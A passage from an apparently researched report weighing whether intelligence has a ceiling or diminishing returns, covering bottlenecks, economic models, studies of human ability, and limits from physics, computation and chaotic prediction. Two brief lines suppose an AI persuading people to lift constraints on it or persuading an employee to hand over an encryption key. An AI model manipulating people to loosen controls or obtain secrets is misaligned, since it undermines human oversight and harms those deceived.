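Whether people overrate intelligence is a separate question from whether it has a ceiling or diminishing returns. If achievement is the square of intelligence, someone who believes it is the cube overrates intelligence, even though returns are increasing and there is no ceiling. And a person who knows about a ceiling or diminishing returns can allow for them and so avoid overrating intelligence.

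Showing that technologists are vain about their intelligence does not show that intelligence has a limit. Kelly's collider argument is about the returns to greater intelligence, and it would be just as good if intelligence had no limit. It counts against forecasts of what machines will achieve, especially those that treat a superintelligence as all-powerful, but not against forecasts of how intelligent machines will become.

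### Beliefs that flatter the believer

Suppose a winegrower says that a daily glass of red wine is good for the heart. Her saying so tells us little, because she would probably say it whether or not it was true, but her interest doesn't make the claim false. If she cites a clinical trial, the trial is as good evidence as if a teetotaller had cited it, though we should check whether she has left out trials that contradict her.

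The same goes for clever people who think highly of cleverness. Suppose they would call intelligence enormously powerful 90 per cent of the time if it were, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't. Their conviction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and should raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. This is very weak evidence for the belief, and it would count against the belief only if clever people were more likely to hold it when it was false than when it was true.

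How much the charge weakens a forecast therefore depends on what the forecast is based on. If people who work in AI are fond of intelligence, that is a good reason to discount a forecast based on their hunches, but it is irrelevant to one based on the speed of light in an optical fibre. Between these extremes, bias probably does harm mainly by keeping people from looking for contrary evidence. Someone who loves intelligence may give good examples of problems it solved but never look for the ones it didn't.

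The belief that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence is flattering too, and comforting, since it would mean we need not worry about a machine that outclasses us. People have believed flattering things about our place in the universe before, such as that everything revolved around the Earth. But neither general human vanity nor the vanity of technologists shows how close we are to the limit.

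### What intelligence needs to work with

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, examines returns to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't believe such systems would transform the world within days, remarking that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he also rejects the view that they would add very little.

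Amodei borrows the idea of a limiting factor from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He asks in the same way what else a task needs besides intelligence, and suggests five things that can hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
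- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work, among which Amodei counts nuclear power and supersonic flight.
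- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Of these, Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute. Given time, a cleverer agent could build a bigger accelerator, invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore expects such an agent to face severe bottlenecks at first and then find more and more ways round them.

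Amodei's main example is biology. He reckons about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talent could speed these discoveries up at least tenfold, because the same few people often make them, often on small budgets. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because some experiments have to follow others.

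CRISPR is good evidence that valuable ideas can lie unused for decades. But it is easy to pick out in hindsight, and a biologist in 1990 would have had to choose it from many bacterial curiosities that led nowhere. The same people may also keep making discoveries partly because of money and reputation, since a famous laboratory attracts the best students. Amodei himself says the tenfold figure is a guess, but he gives a mechanism for it, which *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* finds missing elsewhere.

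Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious because they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago but vastly more power, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. Likewise, an AI that designs a drug needs a laboratory, money and a licence before anybody can take the drug, and people control these things and can withhold them.

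This works well as long as people do withhold them. An AI that is good at persuasion might persuade people to lift some constraints, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI already persuades strangers better than champion debaters do. Still, shifting someone's opinion of a policy by a few points is much easier than getting a regulator to approve an untested drug. A more ordinary risk is that companies give capable systems money and access because it is profitable.

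### When thinking takes 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which the researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 running experiments. If a machine does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. If thinking becomes instantaneous, it still takes 20 weeks. In general, if thinking takes up a share $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

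$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

As $s$ goes to infinity, $S$ approaches $1/(1-f)$. With $f = 0.8$, the project can never go more than five times as fast. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

Infinite speed therefore gives only a fivefold improvement here. But the formula assumes that the machine does the same thinking as the researchers, only faster, and that the experiments stay the same. Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments needed.

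Say the researchers have 16 possible explanations for a disease, all equally likely, and each experiment takes two and a half weeks. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about eight experiments on average, which accounts for the 20 weeks. A cleverer researcher might design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, and would need only four. An even cleverer one might notice that published results already rule out 12 of the 16, and would need only two. With enough laboratories, a team could also test all the explanations at once.

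| Thinking | Experiments in sequence | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 weeks | 8 | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 28 weeks | 3.6 |
| None | 8 | 20 weeks | 5 |
| None | 4 | 10 weeks | 10 |
| None | 2 | 5 weeks | 20 |
| None | 1 | 2.5 weeks | 40 |

Kelly is right that no one can speed up a cell, so the last two and a half weeks remain unless someone invents a faster experiment. But this only limits the speed of a single experiment. Scientists also lose time on experiments that teach them little, and a better thinker could avoid many of these. In this example, better choices and more laboratories raise the limit from 5 to 40.

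Something similar could happen in medicine. According to Amodei, clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. If the drug in the six-year Alzheimer's trial from earlier slows patients' decline by a quarter, and decline is steady, a drug that stopped it completely would produce the same gap between treated and untreated patients in 18 months. Amodei's real example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But a short trial can't reveal side effects that take ten years to appear, so doctors would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

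Some readers think Amodei underestimates what intelligence can do about bottlenecks. In the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter objects that he assumes AI will be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, without arguing that progress would stop there. Another points to a footnote in which Amodei does expect AI to build smarter AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because of decreasing returns to intelligence. This second commenter disagrees with him, arguing that AI could put far more intellectual labour into each bottleneck than our whole civilisation has ever put into any topic, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way round.

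That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a bottleneck as permanent because nobody has got round it yet. But a way round may not exist, and a forecaster who assumes one makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that there is no limit because the limit is unknown. It is better to estimate each bottleneck separately. A third commenter does this for laboratory work, arguing that robots could run experiments at least ten times as fast as an AI that had to work through people. Robots might pipette that much faster without speeding up a culture that needs a week to grow.

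### How much ability helps the ablest people

The economics paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) collects evidence that returns to intelligence diminish among people. It cites a finding that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the top 3 per cent of earners. It also cites the psychologist Lewis Terman's long study of children with IQs above 140, who did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. Terman's team tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low.

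The finding about earnings is less damaging than it looks, because it describes the ability of people at each level of earnings, which doesn't show how a person's ability affects their chances of becoming rich. Suppose there are 1,000 people of outstanding ability and 10,000 who are very able. 500 of the outstanding people and 2,000 of the others earn high salaries, while 10 of the outstanding people and 90 of the others become extremely rich. An outstanding person then has a better chance of a high salary (50 per cent against 20) and a slightly better chance of great wealth (1 per cent against 0.9). But outstanding people make up 20 per cent of the high earners and only 10 per cent of the extremely rich. Average ability can therefore fall as earnings rise at the very top, even when more ability improves everyone's chances.

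Terman's missing laureates are weak evidence too. On the usual IQ scale, about five times as many people score between 130 and 140 as score above 140. Even if people above 140 were three times as likely to win a Nobel Prize as people in the 130s, the 130s would still produce more winners.

*Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) compares exceptionally able people with each other. They were Americans who had scored in the top 1 per cent for their age on the SAT, a university entrance exam, by age 13. About 25 years later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents and scientific publications. Some of the gap may come from the opportunities that high scores bring. But in a related study, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that early scores still predicted patents and publications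 among people with comparable advanced degrees.

These studies are strong evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold within the human range. They don't show that returns are constant or increasing, since achievement can keep rising with ability even if each further gain in ability adds less. They also can't show what happens above the human range, because they cover only people who took the SAT.

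### Toddlers, chimpanzees and culture

Intelligence may not be the only reason humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees, a comparison that people who expect high returns to intelligence often make. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent.

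Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that these skills let children learn the rest of their culture's knowledge. Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, but they have had years of teaching. Human experimenters ran the study's tests, which may have made the social problems easier for children than for apes.

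The anthropologist Joseph Henrich extends this argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where local people had lived comfortably for thousands of years. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills, stranded in the Australian interior, ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people made into cakes. They didn't know all the steps that made it safe, and they died. The explorers were as intelligent as the people around them, but generations of trial and error had produced a recipe that no individual was likely to work out in time. Henrich argues that much of our success comes from such accumulated culture.

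If he is right, comparisons with chimpanzees exaggerate what intelligence can do by itself. The usual reply is that culture also needed a suitable brain. Chimpanzees pass on some habits, but they have had as long as our lineage to accumulate a culture like ours and have not done so. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of the same kinds of cells. A fairly modest change in brains therefore made farming, writing and space travel possible, which suggests that returns to intelligence can sometimes be enormous.

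The reply has merit, but culture may start to accumulate only once in a lineage, so an even better brain might bring no comparable gain. The benefits also came slowly, since our species has existed for something like 300,000 years and farmed for only about the last 12,000. Machines might not have to wait as long, because language models already start with much of what humans have written and their copies can pool what they learn.

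### The 2026 debate about diminishing returns

Economists and AI researchers have argued about this with particular energy in 2026, because AI systems have become much more capable while the economy looks much the same. Kording and Marinescu had already offered one explanation the previous November. They divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, and treat everything it produces as a combination of the two. In one standard formula for such combinations,

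$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $P$ is what the physical sector supplies, $I$ is what the intelligence sector supplies, and $\tau$ sets the weight on the physical side. $\rho$ describes how easily $P$ and $I$ can replace each other. They are complements, like planes and pilots, if $\rho$ is negative, and substitutes, like trains and buses, if it is between 0 and 1.

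To see how much this matters, hold $P$ at 1, give the two sectors equal weight, and let intelligence grow.

| Intelligence | Output if complements ($\rho = -1$) | Output if substitutes ($\rho = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite |

When intelligence and physical inputs are complements, infinite intelligence only doubles output. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". It happens when the physical inputs are fixed, even if intelligence has no ceiling. Their everyday example is cooking, where they know of no recipe that would dramatically increase our enjoyment of food.

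The result depends on the assumption that the two sectors are complements, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. Their baseline takes its value of $\rho$ from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, which is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured $\rho$ for an economy with superhuman AI.

The limit also rises with the physical sector. American capital input grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double about every 21 years. If AI helped people build factories and robots faster, the limit would rise faster too. Kording and Marinescu doubt that robots will follow the pattern of computing. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed considerably.

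Their evidence that returns diminish in practice is mixed. They cite research finding that the productivity of scientific research falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as more researchers produce smaller advances. But this measures the effect of adding people of roughly the same intelligence to a field while its problems get harder. A smarter researcher might make advances that ten additional ordinary ones couldn't. They also cite a 2024 survey which found that generative AI saved American workers as a whole 1.4 per cent of their time. The survey covered much weaker models, at a time when many people hardly used them.

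Smith finds two explanations for the lack of visible change. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. Clifford Sosin argues that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental", because reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts. Smith thinks humans may already be close to the limit at some things, such as judgement and conversation. He says that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart, normal man if asked where to get lunch.

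Richard Hanania made a related argument in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023). He expects someone with an IQ of 120 to be more sensible about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything, because the problem is too hard. Even if he is right, much greater intelligence might still help. A clever dog is no better at calculus than a stupid one, so someone who had studied only dogs might conclude that intelligence is no use for calculus.

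Smith also argues that AI could transform the economy without being much smarter than we are. Companies can build more of it at will, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could also learn practical know-how that nobody has written down, such as the many small tricks that make the German firm Zeiss's mirrors so smooth. And it might exploit regularities in nature that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, which Smith calls "cloud laws". His example is human language, which language models handle well even though linguists never reduced it to simple rules.

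Readers of Noahpinion raised good objections. One was that machines wear out and bring diminishing returns like any other capital, and Smith agreed that there is an equilibrium level. A second was that recording what workers do doesn't reveal why they do it. Another reader thought there was no mystery, because factories take time to build and AI models had been good for only about a year.

Mathematics helps to separate these explanations because it needs few experiments, factories or permits. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. This result would be surprising if greater intelligence stopped being useful at around the human level in every field. It is much less surprising if greater intelligence is still useful, but its benefits are delayed in fields where data, equipment or permission is lacking.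 Economists could test this by comparing companies that already use AI heavily. Their output should keep rising for some time even without better models if delay is the problem, whereas better models should add little even in those companies if returns have flattened.

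## Known limits from physics, computation and prediction

Some limits are already certain because they follow from physics or mathematics and apply to any possible machine, whereas economists may need years to find out what extra intelligence achieves in today's economy. The importance of these limits for a forecast depends on how far above human ability they lie.

### Energy, speed and storage

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, a single 0 or 1. Resetting a bit to 0 destroys the record of its earlier value, and thermodynamics requires the computer to give off some heat in exchange. The minimum is

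$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second.

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Most of the estimates he compared fell between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$, and he saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$.

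An arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If we assume 100, the figures compare as follows.

| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Minimum power | Brain-equivalents that 20 watts could run |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 3 microwatts | 7 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.3 milliwatts | 70,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 29 milliwatts | 700 |
| $10^{21}$ | 290 watts | 0.07 |

The uncertainty is enormous, but in the first three rows a perfectly efficient computer could do the work of hundreds or even millions of brains on the power that one brain uses. The last row can't describe the brain, which is also subject to Landauer's limit, because at $10^{21}$ operations a second each operation could erase only about seven bits.

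Today's chips are far from the limit. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts for roughly $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, which is over two million times the minimum in the table. The limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information but does not cap the total amount of computing. A computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could in principle avoid most erasures, though nobody has built a practical one.

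In 1962, the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast matter can process information. In quantum mechanics, a system with more energy can change faster from one distinguishable state to another. Since a mass $m$ contains energy $mc^2$, he concluded that it can process at most $mc^2/h$ bits a second, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, the limit is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second.

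The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar limit on storage in 1981. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most $2\pi RE/(\hbar c \ln 2)$ bits, where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$. For a sphere with roughly the mass and size of a brain (1.4 kilograms and a radius of 7 centimetres), the bound is $2.5 \times 10^{42}$ bits. A brain with $10^{15}$ connections between neurons, which is a high estimate, would hold only $10^{16}$ bits if each connection stored ten.

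Engineers are unlikely to get close to either figure. Matter reaches the Bekenstein bound only as a black hole, and a machine at Bremermann's limit would have to use all the energy in its own mass, equivalent to about 20 megatons of TNT per kilogram.

All these limits apply to computing, but it is much less clear how much intelligence that computing would produce. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic field, even chess. Most breakthroughs came from finding cleverer ways to search.

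### Problems that no program can always solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone claims that a program called H can do this. A programmer can then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong about D in both cases.

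Kurt Gödel proved a related result in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms.

These theorems rule out an all-knowing machine. But they don't show where the upper limit of intelligence lies relative to humans, because as far as anyone can tell they constrain us in the same way. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate, but few researchers accept this. A problem can also be unsolvable in general but easy in most of the cases people care about. A program that counts down from ten will clearly stop, and in 2006 researchers at Microsoft described a tool that could prove the same about code in Windows device drivers.

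Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long to solve. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

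There are about $10^{98}$ possible routes through 70 cities. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the planet formed, would have processed only about $10^{92}$ bits. So even that computer could not have found the shortest route by checking every one. Yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. The layout of the points let them rule out vast numbers of routes at once.

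Genewein and colleagues likewise argue, in general terms, that the limits of complexity theory are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing than those bounds imply. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need a provably shortest route, and one that is 1 per cent longer would serve it almost as well.

Some problems seem hard in nearly every case, and cryptographers choose them for that reason. A 256-bit encryption key has about $10^{77}$ possible values. If an ordinary computer erased only one bit per guess at room temperature, trying them all would take about $3 \times 10^{56}$ joules. The Sun will emit roughly $10^{44}$ joules in its lifetime. No superintelligence will break such a cipher by guessing. It might still find a mathematical shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists, or persuade an employee to hand over the key.

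### The no-free-lunch argument

In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems. Roughly, averaged over every possible problem, all search methods do only as well as random guessing.

Some critics of superintelligence see this as one case of a wider principle, that whatever an intelligence gains on one kind of problem it must lose on another. They compare a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other species in every habitat. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. They argue that evolution could never produce such a creature, even though we can define it. On this view, there will always be many kinds of intelligence, each better than any generalist at the problems it specializes in.

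A small example shows why the theorem is true and why it matters less than this suggests. A player may open two of three boxes, each of which either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, opening one box gives no information about the others, so every strategy finds one prize on average. If boxes 1 and 2 always match, only four arrangements are possible.

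| Strategy | Average prizes, all eight arrangements | Average prizes when boxes 1 and 2 match |
|---|---|---|
| Open box 1. If it holds a prize, open box 2, otherwise box 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Open box 3, then box 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Open box 1. If it holds a prize, open box 3, otherwise box 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

When a world has patterns, an agent that has learned them does better than one that hasn't. Our world has many patterns. Tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, and objects stay where people leave them. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem averages over all problems, but most of those have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. AIXI can be the best agent on average without contradicting the theorem because its average gives more weight to simpler environments.

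The wider principle is harder to dismiss because trade-offs are real, but they force a loss only on a system that already makes the best use of its resources. A household that spends its whole income can buy more food only by spending less on something else, while a richer household can buy more of everything. Humans outperform lizards at a huge range of problems, and this mostly required a larger brain and a longer childhood.

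Specialised programs may well keep outperforming general ones that use the same computing power. A dedicated chess program plays much better than a language model and needs far less computing power. But a general system can run the chess program when it needs to play chess. And superintelligence means outperforming people, so a machine could be superintelligent even if some specialised program beat it at each task.

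### Chaos and the two-week weather forecast

Limits on prediction are more of a threat to forecasts of superintelligence, because an agent chooses its actions by what it expects them to do. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If the initial error is $e_0$ and it doubles every $T$ days, then after $t$ days it is $e_0 \times 2^{t/T}$. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some level $L$, which happens after

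$$t^* = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{e_0}\right)$$

Making the measurements ten times more accurate divides the initial error $e_0$ by 10. This extends the forecast by $T \log_2 10$, or about 3.3 doubling times, however accurate the measurements were before.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) started GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from almost identical conditions and found that the differences between its forecasts doubled about every day. At that rate, measurements ten times more accurate would extend forecasts by 3.3 days, and an extra 30 days would require measurements about a billion times more accurate.

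Under this formula, forecasting further ahead requires much more precise measurement, but there is no absolute limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. Meteorologists suspect that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Small eddies and clouds change much faster than large weather systems, so the smaller an error is, the faster it grows at first. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. For illustration, the next table shows a case in which each tenfold improvement adds half as much time as the one before.

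| Improvement in measurements | Days gained if errors always double daily | Days gained if each tenfold step adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 6.6 |

In the right-hand column, there is a date beyond which no forecaster can predict, however intelligent and well equipped. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and many meteorologists have believed that it limits day-to-day weather forecasts to about two weeks.

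The two-week limit on weather forecasts is less well supported than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in one of the first global atmospheric models. Later simulations with much more detailed models gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another study estimated that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

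Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran GraphCast, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process hundreds of times. The ten-day forecast error fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts with more precise arithmetic and a longer window, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. The changes were no bigger than the errors weather services normally make when estimating the current state of the atmosphere.

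Vonich and Hakim found the improved starting conditions by repeatedly adjusting them to match weather that had already happened, which a forecaster cannot do in advance. Some of the changes also seem to have made up for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers put the improved starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

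Another problem is that these AI models lack the butterfly effect that is supposed to set the limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained AI models on data from a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Models trained on the full data developed something very like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

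Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only 2 days, and its errors grew in a way closer to what the butterfly effect predicts. Part of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds its own error.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and its reconstructions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather. A model that can do this does not match the physics of the atmosphere very closely, so its behaviour is poor evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

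Newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts at once may have the same weakness. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four of them and concluded that they struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from one starting date and because, in three of the models, the small-scale errors started as large as they could get. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth as much small-scale error and still showed no rapid growth.

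Some AI models can produce realistic weather for months without predicting the actual weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two years each, and several broke down. The most stable, Aurora, could recover realistic weather even when they started it from a picture of a cat, which contains no information about future weather.

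Vonich and Hakim have a reasonable reply to the objection that their models leave out the butterfly effect. Their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model. They think the easiest explanation is that small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly, so the models lose little by leaving them out. But they chose the starting conditions to produce that match, so the match alone can't show that they're right. The evidence would be stronger if the same starting conditions worked in a detailed physical model, or if someone found good ones without hindsight. For now, the two-week limit on forecasts looks more like an estimate than a law of nature, but nobody has issued a reliable daily forecast for a month ahead.

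Even a firm limit on forecasts wouldn't limit achievement to the same degree, because plans that can be changed along the way need much less foresight than fixed ones. For example, a ship's captain who gets a new forecast every six hours can avoid most storms without knowing next month's weather.

### How much room prediction leaves above humans

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because intelligent decisions depend on predictions. He wrote that uncertainty builds up until predictions beyond some point are useless, and that more computing power doesn't help.

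In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that the limits are real but asks how close people are to them. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, from few observations, which actions will best serve one's goals. He uses research on human experts to explore what a better predictor might look like.

Experts mostly rely on recognising patterns. In one example, a fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known existed. He had compared the scene with the many fires he remembered, without being aware of it.

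People develop expert judgment only where there are regular patterns to learn and feedback is quick. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good under these conditions, while experience improves stockbrokers and parole officers much less because they don't have both. A machine would also struggle where there is no pattern to learn. But where a pattern exists and feedback is rare, it could learn from far more cases than any one person sees in a career.

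In unfamiliar situations, experts also run mental simulations, imagining how events might unfold. An early draft of Sotala's paper uses the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, as evidence of how much this can improve. The superforecasters it identified were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

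One method superforecasters used was to break a question down. Bill Flack, asked whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, first worked out what would have to happen for the answer to be yes, and what for it to be no. A machine could follow up many more of these possibilities than he could.

The contest is good evidence that most people, including professionals, were well below the limit set by the available information. Tetlock's earlier research had found that experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this to mean that the task was impossible. The superforecasters' results don't refute that view, because the questions mostly concerned the following year or so. As Kahneman and Klein point out, the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised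 eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and no intelligence could have foreseen the sex of those eggs decades in advance.

Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. In the early draft he also said that limits on prediction hardly seem to restrict AI in practice, but he dropped this from the abstract of the accepted version. The weaker claim is better supported, because the evidence from superforecasters shows that some people predict much better than others, not how much better a machine could predict before it met the same limits.

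### Whether the limits settle what a machine could do

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit on superintelligence, but admit that the list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible. To show why, this report adds the right-hand column below, which applies each limit to ageing.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it might mean for a cure for ageing |
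|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein | Probably nothing, since living cells already repair themselves within these limits |
| Real time | Some experiments can't run faster than the organisms in them | A delay, because it takes years to see whether people live longer |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter would need more space or energy than is available | Little, since young bodies clearly can exist, though turning an old body into one may be much harder |
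| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | Nobody could track every damaged molecule, but a treatment might not need to |
| Complexity | Some problems take too long to solve exactly | Perhaps little, if approximate answers are good enough |
| Logic | No program can settle every question about other programs | No obvious bearing |

Protein folding is a real precedent for the table's complexity row. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard even in some simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins well enough for biologists to use. The table doesn't show whether a cure for ageing is possible, because that depends on facts about ageing that biologists don't yet have.

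A fundamental limit is more informative when the feat is easier to specify. Genewein and colleagues also mention restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating carbon dioxide from air, about 0.44 gigajoules per tonne at today's concentration. Bringing the atmosphere from roughly 425 parts per million back to 280 would mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes, which would take at least $5 \times 10^{20}$ joules, a little less than the world uses in a year. The actual energy needed would be many times higher, because real equipment is much less efficient and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the concentration in the air fell. Physics therefore allows the carbon dioxide to be removed, but only with a very large amount of energy. Biodiversity probably can't be fully restored, because where a species died out and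 left no DNA, the information needed to bring it back is probably gone, and greater intelligence would not recover it.

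## How growth models in AI forecasts treat a ceiling

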